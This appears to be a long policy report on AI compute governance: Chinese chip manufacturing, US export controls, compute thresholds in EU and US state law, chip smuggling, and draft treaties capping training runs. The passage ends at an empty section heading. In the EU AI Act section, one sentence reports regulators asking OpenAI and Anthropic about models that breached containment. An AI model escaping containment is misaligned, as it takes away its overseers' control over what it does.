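Larger groups of chips lose more time waiting for data during training, so Huawei connects its chips very tightly. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them across 16 racks, while Nvidia puts 72 in a single rack. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that the Huawei system needs 6,912 optical modules to do this, or 18 for every AI chip. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on interconnection, so linking many chips may mainly require extra hardware and power, and reduce speed less than one might expect.

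Software also handicaps Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. If these tools lower utilisation from 40% of peak to 30%, the gap per chip grows by a factor of 1.33, from 6.75-fold to ninefold, and the delay at 3× a year rises to two years.

The penalty is smaller for running an existing model. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and at Epoch's assumed price the Ascend 950DT offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Relying on older chips therefore hinders training a new model more than using a stolen or published one.

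### Why manufacturing skill spreads slowly

Chipmaking depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing the work and can't fully write down. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked seven industry experts what China most lacked for making chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined, according to the AI Futures Project. Sources in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

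Manufacturing skill moves with people, and a few of them can matter a great deal. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to SMIC and helped make it a global competitor. Chipmaking machines improve through years of testing in working factories, and a TSMC director described his company and ASML as "one team". Chinese fabs have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines because imported ones waste fewer wafers, so Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to learn this way.

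Even fast progress in manufacturing is slower than progress in algorithms. Between its N+2 process in 2023 and its N+3 process in 2025, SMIC shrank each dimension of its basic circuit cell by about 9.5%, enough to fit about 22% more transistors in the same area. Over the same two years, algorithms that improve 3× a year would cut compute requirements ninefold. Developers can also adopt a published method as soon as it appears, without relying on 5,000 suppliers.

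Once a country has the skill, though, it can spread quickly among that country's chipmakers. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. Sanctions on SMIC alone are then less effective, and inspectors have more factories to watch.

Barnett rates a loss of control over chip production as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Algorithmic progress is also likely to break a compute limit before the spread of chip production does. If a freeze began in 2026 and China got commercial EUV machines in 2038, algorithms would have had 12 years to improve. At 2× a year, the most likely rate under a freeze, compute requirements would have fallen about 4,000-fold by then, far more than the 500-fold drop that the owner of 16 H100s needs.

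### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. When Chinese companies can't buy the best foreign chips, they buy domestic ones, and the revenue pays for better factories. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

Sales figures fit this argument. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the spring of 2026, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, up from an average of 75% in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* cites a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms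 planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on domestic chips from 30% to 46% within a year.

SMIC's revenue is weak evidence about AI processors, however, because its co-chief executive said the surge came mostly from other parts for AI data centres, such as power-management chips. China was also trying to make its own lithography machines before the controls. It founded a company, SMEE, to make them in 2002, and made EUV a national goal in 2015.

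Defenders of the controls reply that total computing power matters more than sales. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This conflicts with Epoch's figures, which imply that a hundredfold rise from Huawei's 2026 level would be nearly four times what Nvidia ships in 2026. The weaker claim that Huawei can't close the gap in the next few years is well supported.

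The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese chip firms more customers and revenue. A ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many chips those firms can make, but it probably also speeds up Chinese toolmaking, because it gives Chinese fabs a reason to try domestic machines they would otherwise reject. No one can observe how fast China's chip industry would have advanced without either ban.

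Relaxing the controls might not reverse the shift to domestic chips. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* that industry observers told the Global Times the shift is now irreversible whatever the United States does. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but if the observers are right, selling China more chips would add to its computing power without slowing its factories. Barnett recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspection under a future agreement, because every new country that can make AI chips is another place where inspectors would have to count them.

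## The record of thresholds and chip controls already in force

The United States began restricting chip sales in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules roughly once a year since. The EU's training-compute threshold took effect in August 2025. No government has revised a threshold it enacted, although the models above and below each one have changed a great deal.

### What each threshold triggers

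| Rule | Threshold | Status in November 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans and safety tests |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents |
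| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also classify a model below this threshold the same way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

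The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. Developers still calculate and declare their own compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check their figures.

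The US order covered data centres as well as models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a reporting duty for any site capable of 10^20 FLOP/s with fast internal connections. Such a site could reach the order's model threshold in about twelve days at full speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

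The order lasted less than fifteen months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which came out the month after President Trump revoked the order. Developers also had to report planned training runs, so the government may have received some reports, but the order gives almost no evidence of whether the 10^26 threshold picked out the right models.

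California's first attempt, SB 1047, in its final form applied only to models that used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million, so the cost test was already the harder one to meet. The amount of computation needed to meet it would also have risen automatically as chips got cheaper.

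Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

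New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and, after amendments, largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Both states reused the 2023 threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a training run of that size in late 2025 achieved what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier, so the threshold exempted much more capable models than it had in 2023.

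### Growing budgets push models over the line

Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about fifty times the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate. Meanwhile, many other developers crossed the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it, up from 24 at the end of 2024, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out.

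Outsiders can't say exactly which models the EU's presumption covers. Epoch rates its compute estimate as precise for only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it on models with known compute. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but the true figure is about 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

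*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from spending on AI and from how developers have divided compute among models. The table gives its median forecasts. The 10^25 figures for 2025 to 2027 are derived from the paper's yearly growth factors.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
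| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

Epoch AI similarly forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's data and assume that past growth continues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Both also leave out models that companies never make public.

Cheaper computing also pushes more models over a fixed threshold. At the price OpenAI paid for GPT-3 in 2020, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $150 million. Harned reports that Clark estimated the cost at only $7 million to $10 million. As the price falls, a threshold meant to spare small companies starts to cover them, even if their budgets never grow.

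### Capable models now fit below it

Better methods, by contrast, let capable models stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released that August, took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are no more than about half of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American ones.

DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both outperform older models well above the EU compute threshold. GPT-4o, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and OpenAI reported about 80% for gpt-oss-120b. These are the developers' own results, and science questions suit reasoning models particularly well, so the scores overstate the two models' advantage on other kinds of work.

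By the earlier formula, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would fall from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the EU's threshold of 10^25 in eight months if requirements fall 3× a year, or in four months if they fall 10× a year. The EU rule took effect 29 months after GPT-4's release. R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and used a fifth of the compute, which implies that requirements fell at least 2.5× a year.

A model that a compute threshold misses is a serious problem only if it is dangerous. Few people now regard GPT-4's abilities as a catastrophic risk, so it may not matter that a developer can match them while staying below the threshold. But the compute needed to match whatever more worrying ability appears next will also fall.

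### Reasoning training and longer running time

When the EU drafted its AI law, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a better model. Reasoning training weakened that link. In this stage, developers give a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program can check, and reward it for solving them.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's first full reasoning model running at its highest effort. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch thinks the extra training behind o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That would raise GPT-4o's estimated total from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to at most 4.2 × 10^25, an increase too small for compute thresholds to capture. Epoch judges that using the same compute for more pre-training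 would have changed the scores very little.

The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Epoch's compute figures are guesses. It also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the higher scores come partly from letting the model run longer. DeepSeek's results are better documented. Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training.

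Compute thresholds can also miss reasoning training that one company adds to another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone could give an open-weight model as much reasoning training as R1-Zero received and stay below that fraction.

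This gap may narrow. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes up most of a developer's budget. Further gains would then add noticeably to total training compute, which thresholds can measure.

#### Effort spent after training

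The compute used to run a model is a more lasting problem, because no training threshold counts it. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 100,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Attempting one problem a thousand times at that length takes 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or two millionths of the compute used to train the model. Repeated attempts help most when the user can check which answer is correct, as with software that either works or fails.

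*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take one trained with 10^26. Ansari offers this as an illustration and did not measure it. His survey finds that neither the EU and US thresholds nor the UK's voluntary approach places any obligation on inference.

Tools and combinations of models have a similar effect. Harned reports that six open models working together beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, although none of them was trained with as much as 10^26 FLOP. This result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because the test measures which answers a judge prefers. Anthropic's Claude Code is a better example for serious work, since it improves a model's programming by giving it access to files and other software.

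Some training compute also goes uncounted. A developer can train a large teacher model outside the EU, distil it into a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one in Europe. Harned points out that the Commission could still classify the smaller model by its capabilities. The US order left out the compute used to generate training text with other models, which the EU includes. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share.

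### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over 20 times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, the quantity on which thresholds are based. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

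Heim and Koessler defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider it the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and it spares most developers. They think tests of what a model can do, rather than compute, should determine what precautions its developer takes. Heim also co-wrote the article by Pistillo and colleagues, which describes a threshold as a filter that needs a mechanism for updating.

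Heim and Koessler's position is closer to Hooker's than it sounds, since they accept that compute measures risk poorly. They disagree about how useful a poor measure can still be. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Hooker's objection is strongest when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody may then examine it.

R1 and gpt-oss-120b show that compute thresholds often miss models that match abilities others reached first. A threshold is much more likely to catch the first model with a new ability, because its developer usually spends heavily on compute. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. A threshold can therefore give a government early warning of a new ability, which is enough for a reporting law. A ban would also have to stop the models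 that follow, and a fixed threshold stops fewer of them each year.

### Raising, lowering or replacing the number

The EU has the clearest power to update its threshold. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the law sets no formula for doing so. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

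Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the political pressure is to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts favour revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 with regular reviews, according to Ansari.

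Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly reduce the regulator's work. Of the 25 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list that have a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed it. But R1 would then be a factor of 25 below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include R1 would bring in many ordinary models, so no single threshold can keep both kinds of error small.

A moving threshold, as Hooker suggested, could cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI projects about 11 such models a year by 2030, compared with 235 above a fixed 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable. But the threshold would rise as leading developers used more compute, allowing developers to train ever more capable models below it. A moving threshold is therefore useful for supervising the leaders but can't serve as a permanent limit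 on what anyone may build.

From 2027, a California agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, in line with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues. The agency can't change the compute threshold on its own, so each revision needs a new vote.

Regulators can also use criteria other than compute. They can test a model's capabilities, as the EU law already allows, but only once the model exists. They can also regulate the developer, as California's revenue test does in part, and Epoch AI suggests going further with rules for whole organisations. Such rules would cover a leading company however it divides its computing between training and use, but they would miss a small developer with an efficient model, or someone who downloads an open-weight model and improves it. Neither criterion can replace a compute limit in a ban, because a ban has to work before training starts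 and apply to people who have no revenue.

### American chip rules since 2022

The US government has changed its chip controls much more often than any regulator has changed a threshold. Officials score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800.

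| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips scoring 4,800 or more that also had very fast connections | Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer mattered | Nvidia lost the H800 market and designed the slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese chip designers lost legal access to the best foreign memory |
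| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, with licences and quotas for much of the world | The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The administration agreed to grant them three months later |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, including the H200 | Licensed sales of much faster chips became possible |

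The first two rules show that a technical limit can fail almost immediately. The H800 had the same peak speed as the H100 for AI arithmetic, and its buyers lost only some speed in exchanging data between chips. The United States took a year to close that gap. The 2023 rule also caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card, which weakened the original exemption for consumer hardware.

The H20 exposed another gap in the rule. Its score of about 2,400 is less than a sixth of the H100's, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it reads data from memory slightly faster than the H100, so the rule did little to slow the running of large models, just when reasoning models were making that use of chips more valuable.

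Later changes to the controls had more to do with politics than with technology. A US administration that hoped to sell more chips abroad replaced the one that had designed the controls. Under the January 2026 policy, China can apply to buy the H200, whose score is almost seven times the H20's. The policy requires testing in the United States and limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold to American customers. Politics can therefore end even a well-designed chip restriction sooner than calculations based on algorithmic progress would suggest.

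### Licensed sales and smuggling

U.S. permission to sell chips to China has not always led to sales. After the U.S. government agreed to license the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the U.S. government had approved small amounts of the H200 for China, but that the company had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

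Illegal trade is harder to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on news reports, sellers' claims and other indirect evidence. Prosecutions give only a lower limit. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each.

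The lowest estimate is 10,000 chips. If they were as fast as the H100 and ran for a year at 40% of their peak, they would perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any threshold now in force. On the same assumptions, the central estimate would give 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, over three times the estimated compute for Grok 4. The chips went to many buyers, some of whom used them to run models, so no single developer had close to that much compute.

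The controls apply mainly at the point of sale. Ansari points out that they depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect shipments diverted through other countries. They also depend on restricted buyers being unable to rent equivalent computing power from cloud companies. The controls provide no way to check any of this.

### What Chinese developers achieved meanwhile

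DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of what a restricted developer can do. The company priced the training run's 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $5.6 million in total. Its 2,048 H800s would have needed less than two months to complete the run. The run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, so it cost about $1.70 per 10^18 FLOP. GPT-3 cost about nine times as much per FLOP in 2020.

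The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments, and it used an hourly price for the chips instead of the much higher cost of buying them, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of setting up a competitive laboratory. It is still relevant to a limit on training, because someone who already has the method and the chips needs to pay only for the run.

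V3 is also a poor test of the later controls, though it shows what the 2022 rule failed to prevent. DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with that rule and could sell legally until October 2023.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier since then. They produce most of the leading open-weight models, and in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

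A seven-month lag is surprisingly short if compute alone determines capability. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute should be about two years behind if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, and one year behind if it falls 10×. For the lag to be only seven months, it would have to fall about 50× a year. Distillation from American models probably explains part of the difference. The compute gap between individual training runs may also be smaller than the gap in total spending, because leading companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments.

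### Whether the controls failed

Critics can point to the short lag, the smuggling and China's growing chip industry as evidence of failure. Defenders reply that the controls limit how much AI work a country can do, and that one excellent model doesn't disprove this. A developer with few chips can still concentrate them on a single training run, but it then has less computing left to test ideas, serve customers or run thousands of AI agents at once.

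The evidence supports defenders of the chip controls when they say the controls limit how many chips China gets. Chinese companies own only about 5% of leading AI computing power, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that chip bans were. The disadvantage also compounds, since the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, or how much better its models would be.

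The critics have the stronger evidence on best-case capability. DeepSeek needed only 2,048 chips for V3, about 1.5% of the central estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, about 76 chips could produce the same result in the same time three years later. Controls that leave a country with 5% of the world's AI computing power may slow its economic or military use of AI, but they leave more than enough for a few large training runs.

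## Treaty designs and estimates of how long they would hold

Several people have drafted treaties that would ban the largest training runs, and a few have estimated how long such limits would work. These estimates are weaker evidence than measurements of models or training runs, because they mostly combine a published rate of algorithmic progress, often the roughly 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found, with judgements about politics and enforcement. The drafts are still useful because they put numbers on each rule, so readers can calculate how much time the rule would gain.

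### A ceiling that moves down

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an end to all large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. The cap, for which he gave no starting figure, would apply to governments and militaries as well as companies.

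The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted the same year would initially ban systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and would require anyone working above 10^21 FLOP to show that they follow safety rules. Member states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year and negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust it. The threshold would stay fixed between reviews. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP just before the next review would achieve what had taken 3 × 10^24 a year earlier. If they improve 60× a year, it would achieve what had taken 6 × 10^25. Yearly reviews are therefore frequent enough if progress is slow, but leave a large gap if it is fast.

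A compute ceiling that falls to keep pace with better algorithms eventually reaches hardware that inspectors don't watch. If the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms improve 3× a year, it drops after 1.5 years to the amount of computation 16 H100s can do in a year. People could then break the ban on a cluster small enough to escape inspection. After 5.4 years, the ceiling drops to what a single RTX 5090 gaming card can do in a year. If algorithms improve 60× a year, the ceiling reaches these two levels in less than five months and 1.5 years, respectively.

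Regulators would also have to decide how far to lower the threshold each time. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that expert panels use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This could track lawful progress, but a secret project would not submit its models for testing. The size of the adjustment would also depend heavily on the test and score chosen. Aaron Scher's estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year across score levels on a single index.

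### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote a much more detailed draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has four main numerical limits.

| Activity | Limit | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025 |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Prevents large changes to models that people have already downloaded |
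| Training with approval and monitoring | Required above 10^22 FLOP | More than hobbyists use by accident |
| Owning chips outside declared sites | Banned above 16 H100s or 1,280 GB of chip memory | Expensive enough to spare nearly all individuals |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, to leave some room for better algorithms. A run of that size costs around $1 million. The institute imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after it wrote. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a run at the ceiling would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, so progress during the negotiations alone could use up the margin below DeepSeek-V3.

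The separate limit on further training exists because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they can try to prevent major improvements to them. The reasoning training behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the limit. The limit would be difficult to enforce, though. On the institute's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so they could repeat R1-Zero's training in about 16 months outside any declared site.

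The same 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. For any run above it, a developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list, which would help inspectors spot the products of banned research. By monitoring these medium-sized runs, the authorities could also see how quickly algorithms were still improving.

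Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared site if necessary, and register the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The institute concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters near the limit.

The draft allows much faster revisions than an annual conference would. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds or the cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. That is fast enough even for progress of 60× a year, but only if both governments keep approving the changes.

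#### The bets behind the numbers

The institute acknowledges that its thresholds are a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty begins. Nobody can confirm this, and the comparison with the human brain is not very reassuring, because its central estimate is also about 10^24 FLOP.

The treaty design also assumes that illegal research after the treaty begins won't make 10^22 FLOP enough, since runs below that level need no approval. The risk extends to larger runs, because an exempt cluster can perform 20 times that much computation in a year and an owner who ignores the law won't ask for approval. The institute acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem, especially in large covert clusters.

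Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, which also assumes that these models can't do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. In August 2025, they judged that the models did not obviously seem able to. If a treaty came after that had changed, inspectors would have to check what models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than detecting a training run.

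### How long the drafters expect restraint to last

Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. By the duration formula, the limit in the 16-chip example, with its 500-fold gap, lasts 20 years only if requirements fall by no more than 1.36× a year. The most likely rate under a worldwide freeze on chips is about 2×, so research restrictions would have to remove more than half of the remaining progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. For the limit to hold against a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s for 20 years, progress would have to stay below about 1.11× a year.

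Partial agreements would delay AI development by much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. These figures cover only the time others need to reach today's frontier, and the time from there to superintelligence is unknown.

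Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than "a few months". He is almost certainly right if that means stopping all progress, because methods improve continually. The claim is much less certain if it means keeping a particular dangerous system out of reach. If the compute needed to build a system falls 3-fold a year, it falls 1.7-fold in six months. At annual rates of 10-fold and 60-fold, the six-month declines are 3.2-fold and 7.7-fold. Even at the fastest of these rates, a system that needs 100 times the legal limit would take more than a year to fall within it. A few months is therefore a reasonable warning for a system just above the limit, but a poor central forecast of how long limits would hold.

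Barnett also rates 15 threats to restraint by how reversible they are. He considers algorithmic progress, new paradigms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips and advances in training across scattered clusters are difficult to reverse, while a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. He gives no probabilities or dates, but the order is plausible, because police can seize a smuggled chip but nobody can withdraw a published method. His paper is not independent support for the draft treaty, because he helped write the treaty and takes the 60× rate from Scher, who also helped write it.

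### Scharre's projections and what happened

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made dated projections for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He expected the cost of training a model of any given ability to fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and price-performance every 2.1 years, which gives

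2^(60/8.4) × 2^(5/2.1) ≈ 141 × 5.2 ≈ 740

A thousandfold is a generous rounding of that figure. Most of the fall in training costs comes from algorithms, so it depends heavily on how fast they improve, which is disputed. At the 1.6× a year that Gundlach estimates for GPT-2's scale with the data held fixed, costs would fall only about 55-fold in five years. At Anson Ho's estimate of 10× a year, they would fall about 500,000-fold.

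The five years end in 2029, but later evidence already bears on several of Scharre's other projections.

| Quantity | Projection | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First run above 10^26 FLOP | Early 2024 | Grok-3, released in February 2025 |
| Largest run in 2025 | 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | $155 million | $170 million at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3 |
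| Cost of matching GPT-4 in 2024 | $4 million | About $7 million for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model |
| Cost penalty for older chips in 2026 | About 7× | 3.4× for Huawei's Ascend 950 |
| Lag of developers without new chips | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 7 months for Chinese models on cyber tasks |

The figures for the largest run in 2025 and the chip penalty in 2026 follow from the growth rates Scharre used. His cost projections have held up well so far. Developers at first scaled up more slowly than he expected, then nearly caught up with his trend. His boldest cost projection is that matching GPT-4 would cost only $250,000 in 2026. At DeepSeek's rate, that buys 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. The small gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used nearly four times as much compute as $250,000 buys, so this projection remains unconfirmed.

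The projected tenfold penalty for older chips by 2027 comes entirely from the hardware trend. A developer who can't buy anything better than a 2020 chip misses seven years of improvement, which at one doubling every 2.1 years is a factor of about 10 (2^(7/2.1)). Scharre called this an upper bound because he assumed that export controls would work perfectly and that China would make no progress of its own, and neither assumption held. The smaller penalty in the table is uncertain because it depends on a guess at Huawei's price.

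He derives his estimate of the lag from the same penalty. If algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months, they make up for a tenfold disadvantage in 2.3 years. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by much less than that, probably because they obtained better chips than he assumed and could distil American models. His projection is therefore a poor guide to how long leaky controls delay a capable country, though it might be accurate for controls without leaks.

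Scharre also saw a benefit in keeping a reporting threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP. He expected leading models to use 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and algorithms to need about five more years to improve enough for a 10^26 run to match them. The threshold would therefore still cover attempts to copy those models in the early 2030s. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, the five years would shrink to two.

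### What each countermeasure buys

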